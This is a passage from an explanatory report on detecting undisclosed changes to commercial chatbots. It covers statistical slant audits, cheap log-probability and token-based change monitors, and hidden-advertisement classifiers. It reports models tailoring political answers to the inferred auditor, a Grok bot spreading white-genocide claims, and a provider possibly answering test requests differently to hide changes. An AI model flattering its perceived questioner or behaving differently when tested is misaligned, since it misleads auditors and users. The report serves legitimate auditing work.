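The p-value also doesn't measure how large a change is. With enough answers, even a trivial change will produce a very low p-value. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), which describes a closely related test, estimates the size of the change from the measured difference between the two sets of answers and uses the p-value only to judge whether chance could explain that difference. Like Prompt Detective, its test can detect only differences that affect the similarity scores. An edit that replaced one recommended candidate with another and left the rest of the answer alone might barely move the vectors, even though the change would matter a great deal to a voter.

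Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing a model's answers with political parties' positions to find out whether a change is political. They warn that existing methods for this may cost too much to run often and may miss subtle changes in framing.

Another problem with these methods is that models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models with the usual prompts for such audits, and all six answered more like Democrats than Republicans. But when asked which answer the person behind such a prompt would want, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Part of the measured lean may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to the tester.

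This matters less for a comparison over time. If the tester asks the same questions in the same way, the model will probably make the same guess about who is asking in March and in April, and the effect will largely cancel out. The results may still not apply to other users. An edit could change the model's answers to people it takes for conservatives but not to someone it takes for an academic. A company could also give different users different prompts, and a tester would then learn only about the prompt on their own account.

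False alarms add up when a tester repeats the test. Someone who checks 20 topics every day at the 5% level will get one false alarm a day on average, even if the company never changes anything. The chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% for each topic would reduce false alarms to about 18 a year, but meeting a stricter threshold takes more answers. In the bypass example, the lowest possible p-value with four answers from each month was 2.9%, which is too high, but with ten from each month it would be about 0.001%.

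The tester can also repeat the test after an alarm, since a real change should show up again. But if the baseline answers saved in March happened to be unusual, they will also differ from the answers in April, May and June, and every repeat will seem to confirm a change. The tester can avoid this by reserving some of the baseline answers and using them only to check alarms.

### Cheaper checks that can run every hour

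Monitoring has often been too expensive to continue. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's much cheaper method sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them and uses random shuffling to judge whether the averages have changed. An hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In laboratory tests, the method could detect one step of additional training.

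The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, including one to Grok 4, which was one of the 14 xAI endpoints they followed. In June and July 2025, they had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details. So outsiders can detect a change, but they may not be able to find out what it was.

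Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without them. For some inputs, two next tokens are almost equally likely, so the model's output varies between them even at the setting with the least randomness. A tiny change to the model usually makes one token clearly more likely, and the model then returns that token every time. The researchers found such inputs by sending short prompts three times each and keeping those that got different replies. They then checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced one Mistral model with another.

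Both papers cite the three Grok incidents of 2025 as reasons for this work, but neither shows that its method would have caught them. The laboratory tests changed the models' weights, not their system prompts. The methods would probably detect a new prompt too, because a model's next token depends on all the text before it, but they might also flag a trivial edit such as a corrected comma. The methods also monitor APIs, whereas in May and July 2025 the faulty instructions went to the bot that replies on X. A monitor connected to the business version of Grok, which ran without the bot's added prompt, would probably have detected nothing unusual while the bot was writing about white genocide on X.

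A provider that wanted to hide a change could try to recognize these very short test requests and answer them as it did before. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. They see their method as an inexpensive first check that could prompt a fuller investigation. For political slant, this could be a comparison like Kröger and Barkett's, with ordinary-language questions on many subjects.

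### Judging a single answer

Researchers have come closest to detecting slanted answers without a baseline to compare them with when the slant is a hidden advertisement. *IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors entered in a competition to decide, from the text alone, whether a chatbot's answer contained an advertisement. They got F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00. F1 combines the share of advertisements that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

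Discreet advertisements were harder to find. In another part of the competition, the organizers ran their own classifier on answers from a model that the team had trained to advertise less noticeably. The classifier raised no false alarms, but it found only 71% of the advertisements. The two results come from different classifiers, so discretion may not explain the whole drop. Still, a detector that misses 29% of advertisements would quickly expose a company that put them in thousands of answers, if somebody ran it on enough of those answers.

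Political slant is harder to detect than advertising. An advertisement has to mention a product or service, which a classifier can look for. A slanted summary of a city budget may contain only accurate sentences that would also belong in a fair one. The classifiers that Srivastav and colleagues tested often failed even on overt influence when the context was new. A tester needs many of a chatbot's answers about budgets to see that it consistently mentions the tax rise before the library. They also need answers from before an edit to the system prompt to connect the pattern with that edit.
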